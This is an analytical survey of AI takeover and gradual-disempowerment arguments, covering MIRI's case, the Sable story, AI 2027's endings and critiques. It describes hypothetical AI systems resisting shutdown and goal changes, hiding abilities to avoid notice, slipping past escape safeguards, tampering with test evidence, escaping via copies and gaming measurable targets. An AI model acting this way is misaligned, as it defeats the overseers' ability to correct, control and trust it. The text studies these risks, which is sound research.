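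In a market, systems with different skills and owners would trade with each other, and the superintelligence would be a property of the whole, much as a stock market can take account of more information than any one trader has. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect superintelligence to be similarly plural and social. They call the usual picture of one giant mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption", partly by analogy with earlier major transitions in evolution. The comparison is suggestive, but evolution had no way to copy a trained brain. Copying makes uniform collectives easy to create, and Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's AI teams are often one general model with different instructions.

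Humans could gradually lose control in a market like this without any AI system planning it. People would lose influence as companies and governments stopped needing them.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a form of superintelligence with no central agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing set of systems that each do a limited job. One of these services develops new ones. When somebody needs a job done that no existing system can do, it builds and tests a system that can. The set can therefore take on any task, even though no single system can do everything.

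Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might know more physics, philosophy and history than any person, and use all of it only to turn one text into another. Its job would end when the translation was done, and it would have no reason to make plans about the world. It wouldn't need to redesign itself, because a separate development process would improve it, and developers could test each version before release. Agents would still exist, and in a 2018 talk published by Effective Altruism, Drexler describes them as useful products of such a system but not central to it.

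The industry has gone only partly in this direction. Developers mostly train a model and then release it in a fixed form. But they have concentrated on models that can do many jobs, and they increasingly run them as agents, which Drexler thought would offer "no compelling value". Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure toward autonomy to continue because human supervision is slow and expensive. They also warn that even a system that only answers questions might have an incentive to manipulate its users, for example into asking questions with more predictable answers. A superintelligence made up of limited services looks possible, but developers probably won't build one unless someone insists on it.

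It would make a machine takeover less likely but would do little to prevent human misuse. Drexler's list of risks includes services that "could empower bad actors". A would-be dictator, or someone who wants to build a biological weapon, needs only systems that follow instructions. Astronomical suffering doesn't depend on a particular form either, since a single cruel agent or an ordinary market could cause it.

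### Limits on any intelligence

Any superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and no signal can go faster. A person barely notices such a delay, but for a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, like Bostrom's brain emulation, it would amount to more than ten minutes of thinking. Such a mind would have trouble functioning as a single mind if its parts were on different continents.

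Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information and a maximum amount of information that a given space can hold. Present computers are far from these limits, so they could still improve a great deal. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that progress could stop much earlier, for instance when silicon chips or neural networks reach their own limits. People who picture the end point as a perfectly rational being tend to overlook this possibility.

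Computational complexity, the amount of computing a problem requires, is a different kind of limit. Suppose a scheduling problem takes twice as long to solve with every job added, and a computer can handle at most 100 jobs. A thousand times as much computing power would raise that maximum to only 110. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) would grow ten-billion-fold if recent trends lasted another decade. That would raise the maximum to only 133 jobs.

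A good schedule is nearly as useful as the best one and can be far easier to find. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. Perfect play would require searching an impossibly large number of positions, but programs play extremely well without it. We can therefore infer little about what a superintelligence could achieve from a proof that nobody can solve a problem exactly. Some of these limits are also unproven. In 2026, AI systems proposed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly the work needed to solve certain logic problems must grow as the problems get larger.

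Chaotic systems such as the weather limit prediction in a similar way, because small measurement errors grow. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. Human behavior has the further problem that nobody has reliable data on everyone's changing feelings and circumstances. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of crime. Statistics can show roughly when and where it is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime at what moment.

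This makes it implausible that a superintelligence could plan a country's politics years ahead, move by move. But it might not need to, just as a sailor can reach port by correcting course without predicting individual waves. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner could lose an unbalanced game, as the best chess program would if it started with only a king.

Every learner also needs data. Suppose there are a million equally likely explanations for a disease. A yes-or-no test can at best rule out half of them, so it takes at least 20 tests to be sure of finding the right one. A researcher who checked the explanations one at a time would need about 500,000 on average. Intelligence can therefore save many experiments, although real ones are noisy and rarely rule out exactly half. It can't eliminate the need for them, and even AIXI, the theoretical ideal, has to learn from observations.

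Coming up with the right explanation may be harder than testing it. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If they are right, systems trained mainly on human writing may struggle to go beyond human concepts. Nobody has run the experiment, so this remains an intuition. AI proofs of famous theorems don't refute it, because a system can find a proof by combining existing concepts.

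### Decisive technologies or slow bottlenecks

Researchers disagree most about how fast a superintelligence could run experiments and build things. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that physical experiments would hold back even a superintelligence, because it would have to wait for each hypothesis to be tested and start again when one failed, as most do. More laboratories would allow more tests at once, but many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

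Construction is slow too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI depends on power, cooling and data centers, which expand only as fast as people can build them. Ord says that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, though AI might shorten that.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect much faster and more disruptive change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for early work on rights for digital beings and on legal rules for claiming property in space. Their reasoning is based partly on how much thinking would become available. Genewein and colleagues cite MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 10,000 copies into more than six million within two years.

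Dario Amodei's position lies in between. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about the same "powerful AI" he described in his 2024 essay. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his ideas, lists five limits on such an AI: the time experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human resistance and physical law. Even with these limits, the 2024 essay predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. A whole country of geniuses would then speed up biology only about tenfold, with most of the extra thinking wasted, but this would still be the fastest progress in the history of medicine.

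AlphaFold supports both sides. Finding a single protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold can often predict one in minutes, so the apparent physical bottleneck was partly a lack of good prediction. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had spent decades working out. A superintelligence could probably bypass many experiments in fields with similar data, but far fewer where nobody has collected it.

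Bottlenecks are most likely to slow a superintelligence's work on technologies that need new materials, factories or tests on living people. A fusion plant, for example, takes years to build even from a perfect design. Software is the least likely to be held up, because a system looking for security flaws can test an idea in seconds and use what it finds the same day.

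## Takeover by a superintelligence with the wrong goals

Takeover means AI systems gaining decisive power over people against their will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the starkest case for expecting it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but only for superintelligence built "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques", as a sympathetic reviewer explains in *Book Review*. The reviewer agrees, but would add "probably" before "dies".

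MIRI's February 2025 essay *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly. MIRI's research leaders consider extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence, not just the worst plausible one, and put the chance of it at 90 percent or more unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### Why training may leave the wrong goals

MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals in the limited sense that it would keep steering the world toward a particular outcome, whether or not it had desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it finds a new plan whenever an opponent blocks the old one, and nothing the opponent says will make it play less well. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects must be similarly persistent, because such projects keep running into obstacles. Companies want AI that can finish such projects,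 so they will keep building more persistent systems.

Engineers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its behavior scores well, and different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose a company rewards a system for code that passes its tests. The system might learn to try to write good code, to pass tests by any available means, or to please whoever can retrain it. While the tests are good and the developers are watching, all of these goals lead to the same code. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that training on behavior is a very imprecise way to choose a goal, because behavior leaves much about the goal undetermined.

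The scenario *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, describes how this could happen. A model picks up drives that help it complete its training tasks, such as understanding the task clearly and presenting its results in the best light. Its developers also train it on a written list of principles. They can see that it has followed the list so far, but not whether it values honesty for its own sake or has only learned to be honest about things they can check.

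MIRI's main analogy compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread an organism's genes, but instead of that goal it gave people desires such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led to a good diet and now leads to junk food. An AI system might likewise learn to pursue something that only coincided with its developers' aims during training. The difference would show only when the system had new options.

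Testing may not reveal the problem beforehand. MIRI compares this testing to judging how someone would use real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A system that couldn't take over has reason to behave well, whatever its goals. Developers normally improve AI by fixing failures after they happen, which doesn't work if the first serious failure is fatal.

### Why very different goals favor power

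Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any degree of intelligence. If that is right, nobody can count on a superintelligence to notice that its goal is bad and choose a better one. The thesis doesn't imply that bad goals are likely, so MIRI's case still depends on its claims about training.

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's term for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same things as means to those goals. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, more energy and less interference. Neither could achieve much after being shut down, so both would have reason to avoid it even without a survival instinct. Each would also have reason to stop people from changing its goal, since the paperclip system would make fewer paperclips if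 it had a different goal.

A system with a reason to resist people will not necessarily do so. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it escapes human control, 5 units if it accepts a shutdown, and none if it tries to escape and fails. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5 percent. But if people let it keep working under supervision and it can achieve 60 units that way, it should try only if the chance is above 60 percent. A misaligned system with poor odds might therefore cooperate for years, and people could not predict from its good behavior what it would do once the odds improved. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to wait like this until it can win.

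### Why people would lose and have no special protection

As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 190 years of thinking every week. MIRI expects humans to fare in a war against them as an eleventh-century army would against a modern one.

MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments would slow this nation down. It replies that fast thinkers would prepare each experiment as carefully as engineers prepare a space probe, and would favor very small machines because those work quickly. But careful planning can't supply data that nobody has collected, so this reply is weaker if a takeover depends on technologies that require new science than if it could rely mostly on existing computers, money and people.

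MIRI adds that a superintelligence could try many approaches at once and would need only one to work. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because one good defense could stop several of them, and people who noticed a failed attempt would be on guard against the rest.

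The argument concludes that a superintelligence that had taken control would have no reason to spare anyone. It could kill people without hating them, as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site. People use land, energy and matter that it could use for its goal, and they might build a rival system. Even if it ignored them, waste heat from its industry could make the planet uninhabitable.

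According to the economic law of comparative advantage, a superintelligence could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. Some people therefore object that it would be better off trading than taking over. But the law doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, and it assumes that nobody takes the other's property by force. If a person's work is worth 2 units a day to the system, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would let its machines produce 50, the system gains more by taking the land and energy. MIRI points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The horses that remained depended on people's affection, and people could survive in the same way only if the system cared about them.

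### Sable and the two endings of *AI 2027*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the argument with a story about Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the story's heading as "One Extinction Scenario". AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling, quotes the book's description of Sable's abilities. Sable remembers what it learns, thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words, and gets better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours. In that time it produces over a trillion of these lists, and a person would need 14,000 years to think that many words.

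Galvanic's half a dozen or so safeguards against escape all worked on earlier models. But Sable develops new ways of thinking that the safeguard meant to raise the alarm doesn't detect. While working on a set of mathematics problems, Sable chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because a proof would attract attention. It then influences its own further training and makes sure that a smaller model based on it shares its aims. Eventually it builds a specialist in biomedicine, and a pandemic sweeps the world in several waves.

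The video leaves out some of Sable's stranger abilities. Its version of Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies, like a more capable form of current AI, which suggests that the story doesn't depend on a new kind of machine. But this also makes secrecy harder for Sable, because developers can read reasoning in words and the copies have to communicate.

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, depends more on competition. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, retells it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates most of its programming, and China steals its model. AI then improves AI so quickly that superintelligence follows within about a year. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment work. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

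In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. The misaligned AI builds a successor that shares its goals. Governments and businesses hand over more and more decisions, partly because any country that refuses would fall behind, and robots build more robots. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a treaty that seems to end the arms race, but both are misaligned and the treaty serves only them. By 2030 people have little real power left. The AI has waited until it can certainly survive without them, and it now kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon.

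In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of developing AI, and the new system is aligned. The two stories are otherwise similar, down to a treaty with a misaligned Chinese AI, so humanity survives rather than going extinct because a few months of technical work happens to succeed. The authors considered the race ending more likely. They tried to write a good ending that would still be plausible if alignment took longer, but Lifland says they couldn't make the politics believable.

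The story's details are much less certain than its general direction. For example, the AI ends up valuing power and resources for their own sake, and Lifland recalls the authors giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. They were more confident that its goals would be wrong in some way. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the project had proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, far more than a few months' delay. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, starting with an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers that governments would need to stop advanced AI development.

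### When several superhuman AIs compete

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, accepts being shut down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now calls this a flaw. Steven Veld explores what might happen instead in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It also gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it.

Agent-4 expects a shutdown, so it lets a Chinese theft succeed and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The rival companies merge, and their system, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, so the results are unclear, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then, copies of it have escaped. Agent-4 tells other governments that America wants to rule the world, and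 more than a dozen accept its offer of help.

The allied AIs have access to several countries' weapons but estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, so they bargain with Elara-3, and they agree to split the universe. The Chinese AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. A jointly designed AI enforces the deal, which most people know nothing about. Humanity survives and spreads to other galaxies but loses three quarters of what it could have had. If territory is a fair measure of humanity's potential, that loss is an existential catastrophe, even though people prosper.

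The bargain looks generous to the side with a 10 percent chance of winning. People might have had up to a 90 percent chance of keeping everything, and they settled for 25 percent. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, dislikes gambling. These motives are reasonable, but they could let a misaligned AI gain a great deal by threatening a war it would probably lose. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of crises and treaties "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic".

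Having more competitors doesn't clearly make people safer. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of aligning their system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single company, but the chance that at least one fails is 97 percent. The outcome then depends on whether aligned systems can contain misaligned ones. Veld thinks aligned systems have the advantages of honesty and public support. Misaligned systems, however, can break laws, harm people and act without permission. Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project's team, which is partly why Elara-3 works.

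### What the three stories assume

| Assumption | Sable | *AI 2027*, race ending | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI far exceeds people at the skills a takeover requires | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. It has lasting goals that its developers did not intend | Needed | Needed | Needed, but one rival is aligned |
| 3. People fail to contain it in time | Needed: a safeguard misses it | Needed: leaders see warnings and continue | Needed: copies escape before the shutdown |
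| 4. AI improves AI very quickly | Not essential: running on many machines gives it an early advantage | Needed | Needed |
| 5. Companies or countries are racing each other | Not essential | Needed | Needed |
| 6. No aligned AI is strong enough to protect people | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 7. AI can eventually manage without human workers | Needed | Needed | Not needed for the bargain |
| 8. Its goals give it no reason to let people live | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

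Better alignment methods, or a reliable way to detect bad goals early, would make all three stories less likely. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would do much more to prevent the *AI 2027* ending than to prevent the Sable ending, which requires only one careless company.

### Where the argument is weakest

If a superintelligence has a goal that more power always helps it achieve, nothing in that goal protects people, and it can defeat them, it has every reason to take over. This inference is valid, but people who doubt the conclusion question whether all the premises are true. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book she reviews, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't fully explain some of them.

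A system can be persistent without being ambitious. Stockfish pursues a win relentlessly, but it does nothing to obtain a faster computer or prevent anyone from switching it off, because its goal concerns only the chessboard. MIRI can fairly reply that Stockfish has no model of computers or switches, whereas a superintelligence would. But a system can model the wider world without having goals about it, like Drexler's superb translator, whose goal concerns only the text. Instrumental convergence applies to systems with open-ended goals, and how many future systems will have such goals depends partly on what developers choose to build.

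MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, comparing them to losing lottery tickets. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so the number of possible bad goals doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Most possible arrangements of letters are gibberish, yet language models write readable sentences because training favors a tiny set of arrangements. MIRI needs to show that training favors bad goals, or at least fails to favor good ones.

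The evolution analogy is meant to fill this gap. It shows that a simple training target can produce a mind that wants something else, but nobody supervised natural selection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised selective breeding as a closer comparison, since breeders choose animals for the temperament they want and often get it. MIRI's defenders answer that dog breeders start with an animal whose basic nature they already know, while AI developers start with nothing comparable. Critics reply that developers can specify billions of examples of the behavior they want, far more than any breeder could. Neither comparison shows what happens when the trained system becomes much more capable than its trainers. The evolution analogy is a good reason to worry about alignment, but it is weak support for putting the chance of extinction above 90 percent.

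Some critics say Bostrom's version of the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say a system must be good at everything, including understanding people, to defeat humanity, but that the argument treats intelligence as only skill at finding means to ends when it claims the system could keep an absurd goal. This objection is weaker than it looks, because plenty of people have understood moral philosophy very well and still wanted terrible things.

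A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* argues that its conclusions effectively depend on AI advancing very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If developers had three years with near-human systems first, they could study misalignment in machines that couldn't yet take over and use those machines to help with alignment research. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for that research. Even so, three years of failures that people survived would leave developers less uncertain about the first dangerous system.

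### Amodei's objection to the single-minded power-seeker

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that powerful AI might take over but rejects the claim that it is bound to try. He thinks the pessimists' argument tacitly assumes that an AI system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that its models are psychologically much more complicated. An Anthropic blog post suggests a possible reason. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want, so it learns many humanlike "personas", which developers then use to build an assistant. Amodei still sees several routes to disaster. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction or conclude that humanity deserves to die.

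Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose a system values staples and paperclips, and its total satisfaction is:

ln(staples) + 2√(paperclips)

If staples and paperclips take the same resources to make, the system does best by making as many staples as the square root of the number of paperclips. With resources for 110 items, it makes 10 staples and 100 paperclips. With resources for 10,100, it makes 100 staples and 10,000 paperclips, so the paperclips' share rises from 91 to 99 percent. With enough resources, a system with two goals, or a hundred, can look almost like a system with one. It would also seek more resources however many it already had.

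This answers Amodei's narrow point about numbers, but the staples still get ten times as much as before. If the formula included people's welfare instead of staples, a more powerful system would do more for people, even as their share of its resources shrank. The reply therefore assumes that none of the system's many goals is a real concern for people, and Amodei's evidence about humanlike motives is relevant to that assumption. The reply also assumes that the system maximizes a fixed formula, and Amodei doubts that AI models work like this.

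Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responds to that doubt in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that only two ways of getting AI to do impressive things work in practice. The AI can imitate people, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Imitation produces fairly decent behavior because most people are fairly decent, but search produces ruthless behavior by default. For example, a system that searches for ways to satisfy the rule "it's bad to lie" may in effect learn that it's bad to get caught lying.

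Byrnes believes today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people, which is why they seem humane. But he doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. Humanity built all of science from nothing, without outside help, and a superintelligence should be able to do something similar. Byrnes argues that to do this, the models would have to keep choosing new ideas according to whether they worked. Over the centuries, the results of those choices would outweigh whatever the models had learned from imitating people.

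Humans are a counterexample, since they search for ways to get what they want and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes their restraint to evolved social instincts and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent. A commenter on the essay suggests that a model trained on human writing may already have picked up something like those instincts, and could keep them while learning by search. This is probably the best version of Amodei's objection, because it could hold even if training takes AI well beyond human ability, as long as some humanlike restraint survives.

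This disagreement became more urgent in 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. This shows that they can go beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field, though they have not yet done so for centuries on end. If this ability came from imitation, then imitation can achieve more than Byrnes expected, and Amodei's case is stronger. If it came from reinforcement learning, which rewards success, then companies are already building more of the kind of system Byrnes fears. Developers could investigate this by giving a model with humanlike restraint more and more reinforcement learning on long projects, and checking whether the restraint weakens when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

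## Gradual loss of human control

People could gradually lose control of their future if companies and governments hand AI one job after another because it does each job better, until they can no longer take the jobs back. This would not require a coup, or perhaps even an AI system that aims to rule or far exceeds human ability. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this is plausible enough to plan for, and they call it an existential risk because the loss would be worldwide and permanent.

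### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have partly because of laws and good intentions, but also because these systems depend on people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs most of the population to go along. Songs, religions and political ideas survive only if people pass them on. A system that treats people badly enough risks losing their labor or consent, which creates pressure to treat them better.

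AI could fill nearly all of the roles people now hold in the economy, culture and government. As it does, institutions would face less pressure to serve people, even if no law changes and nobody in charge becomes less kind. People would lose their jobs and then their say in business decisions. AI would produce more and more of what they read and watch, and some of it would exploit their weaknesses. The state may become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no real place for citizens.

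Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies with large AI profits can lobby for weaker rules, and a government that depends on taxes from those profits has reason to agree. Both can use AI to shape public opinion, which makes it harder for people to organize against either.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year, of which $600 billion goes to wages and $400 billion to profits. The government taxes both at 30 percent and collects $300 billion, including $180 billion from wages. If half the workforce stopped working for a year, the government would lose $90 billion in wage taxes, or 30 percent of its revenue. It would lose more as idle factories stopped making profits.

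Now suppose AI takes over most jobs. Output triples to $3 trillion, but wages fall to $150 billion. At the same tax rate, the government collects $900 billion, only $45 billion of it from wages. If half the remaining workers stopped working, the government would lose $22.5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its revenue, and the automated factories would keep running.

The government would probably change its spending next. Schools and hospitals used to pay for themselves in part because educated, healthy workers paid more tax, but the same money would now bring in more revenue if spent on power stations and data centers. A company that supplied a third of the government's income could also threaten to move abroad, and no group of citizens could make a comparable threat.

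Citizens would still have the vote, but governments respect elections partly because ignoring them could lead to strikes, riots and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Strikes would now do little damage, and AI police and soldiers would not refuse. A government could then postpone an election, or limit who may stand in it, at much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

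*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how job losses could leave people unable to afford to survive, and recommends making sure that people's needs are met. A basic income could keep everyone fed throughout the loss of control and prevent a great deal of misery, but it would give citizens no leverage if the government could stop it at any time. Shares in the AI companies would give them some leverage, as long as the courts still protected ownership.

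Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, since pumping oil takes few workers and some of these governments largely ignore their citizens. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on most people's work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs people for almost nothing.

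### Getting what can be measured

An earlier account, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check whether he does. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects AI to help people with both kinds of goal, but far more with the measurable kind.

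Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. There are 1,000 crimes a year, and victims report 600 of them. If the system prevents a tenth of all crimes, reports fall to 540. If it instead makes reporting so tedious or frightening that victims report only 30 percent of crimes, reports fall to 300, but nobody is safer. A system that tries many policies and keeps whatever lowers the number of reports will tend to discourage reporting, even if it has no desire for power.

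People would notice many such failures at first and choose better measures. But as the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to check for failures too, and would have to judge those AI checkers by something measurable. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer, so experts would disagree about whether there was a problem. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Ben Pace, summarizing the discussion, compares giving up AI at this stage to a more extreme version of living like the Amish.

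*What failure looks like* also describes a more violent ending. Some AI systems may come to seek influence for its own sake. Training and testing might not remove them, because they would do their jobs well and cooperate as long as people could punish them. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might cause so many failures at once that people could not recover, and the systems would no longer need to cooperate. The change could also happen quietly, for example if a general gave an order and the automated army ignored it. This scenario resembles the sudden takeovers that MIRI fears, except that the systems would already be running much of the economy.

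Even a gradual loss of control could happen quickly. In the comments on the post, Christiano says that people could lose the ability to steer society over a brief period, and that an AI takeover might follow after roughly a year. The account assumes that AI spreads widely before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If progress is faster, he expects much the same problems to arise inside a single AI company.

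### Small failures that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that society could collapse from the combined effect of harms such as disinformation, job losses and surveillance, which researchers usually treat as separate from existential risk. Together, these harms could wear down society's ability to recover until some shock does irreversible damage, even if no single AI system is very powerful.

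The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake content is so common that rational public debate is almost impossible, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and years of disinformation make it hard for people to cooperate on restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

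A simple model shows how the same shock could be minor in one decade and disastrous in the next. Suppose each system that fails brings down an average of 0.5 others. One initial failure then leads to 1 / (1 − 0.5), or two, failures in total. If the average rises to 0.9, the total is ten. Above 1, the failures can keep spreading until few systems are left. On a normal day, a society at 0.9 might look much like one at 0.5, so people could get close to 1 without realizing it. Kasirzadeh therefore wants a network of oversight bodies to watch for damage building up across different sectors, as financial regulators do for banks.

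The weakest part of this account is the claim that society could not recover, since civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is now far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can reach everyone, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from most of the disruption.

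### How the accounts differ and what they assume

| Account | How people lose control | Speed | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing their labor and consent | Step by step, with no decisive moment | No |
| Christiano, measurable goals | AI pursues targets that stop matching what people want | Possibly only a few years | No |
| Christiano, influence-seeking AI | AI systems stop cooperating | A slow build-up, then a sudden break | Some AI systems do |
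| Kasirzadeh | Accumulated damage turns a shock into a collapse | A slow build-up, then a rapid collapse | Nobody intends the collapse, but people intend some of the attacks that lead to it |

In Kasirzadeh's story, institutions stop working, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* they work very well without people. This difference matters for policy because more reliable AI would help prevent the collapse but would also give companies and governments more reason to replace their staff.

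These accounts rest on six main assumptions:

1. AI becomes good and cheap enough to take over a large share of human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* requires it to take over nearly all of it, including government and policing.
2. Companies and countries that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. Institutions serve people largely because they need them, so laws and habits would not protect people for long. Only *Gradual Disempowerment* depends heavily on this.
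4. People fail to respond effectively while they still have the power to do so.
5. AI doesn't give people enough help to make up for that failure.
6. People cannot reverse the loss later.

None of these assumptions requires a superintelligence, although one would make the first and the last more likely.

### Whether people would correct course

The fourth assumption looks doubtful, because people would have time to react to a gradual loss of control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that it may be too late to respond to a takeover or a coup once the danger is obvious. The effects of a gradual loss of control would appear earlier, and people could study them as they happened. Voters could demand a share of AI profits, and owners could replace an AI manager that stopped serving them.

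One problem with this reply is that people's power to respond would shrink as the evidence grew. In the tax example, a strike by half the workforce costs the government at least 30 percent of its revenue at the start, when citizens have little to complain about, but only 2.5 percent by the time they have lost a great deal. Owners would keep their legal power for longer, but Christiano expects them to rely on AI advisers, which might only convince them that their decisions had an effect. If the owners did keep real control, a small group would rule, and everyone else would still be disempowered.

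AI systems could also resist attempts to reverse the change. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". AI systems that didn't want the change undone would then be doing almost all the world's work, and together they could stop people from undoing it.

That assumes the systems are misaligned, but aligned AI might help people keep control. The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, doubts that people would stay in partial control for long. He expects that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and then undo most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media systems that maximize clicks. If people had already lost the ability to do this, he expects they would go on to lose almost everything. Christiano is also fairly optimistic, and thinks people will most likely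 solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that aligned AI could be much better than human decision-makers "on all dimensions" and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. People can hand over decisions without losing power. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is still in charge as long as they can change doctors, and citizens could likewise stay in charge of an AI government if they were able to dismiss it.

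Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Even if every company had an AI system that did exactly what the company asked, these systems would still replace workers and lobby for weaker rules, because companies would ask them to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise expects people to voluntarily give such systems more and more power, and doubts that humans would survive for long afterward.

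A commenter on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's essay disagrees, saying corrigibility would solve this problem. Corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, but researchers use the word in several senses. If a system accepts correction only from the company that runs it, the public is no better off. A system that also protected the public's ability to correct companies and governments would help a great deal. Companies might not choose to build one, so citizens would have to insist on it while they still had leverage.

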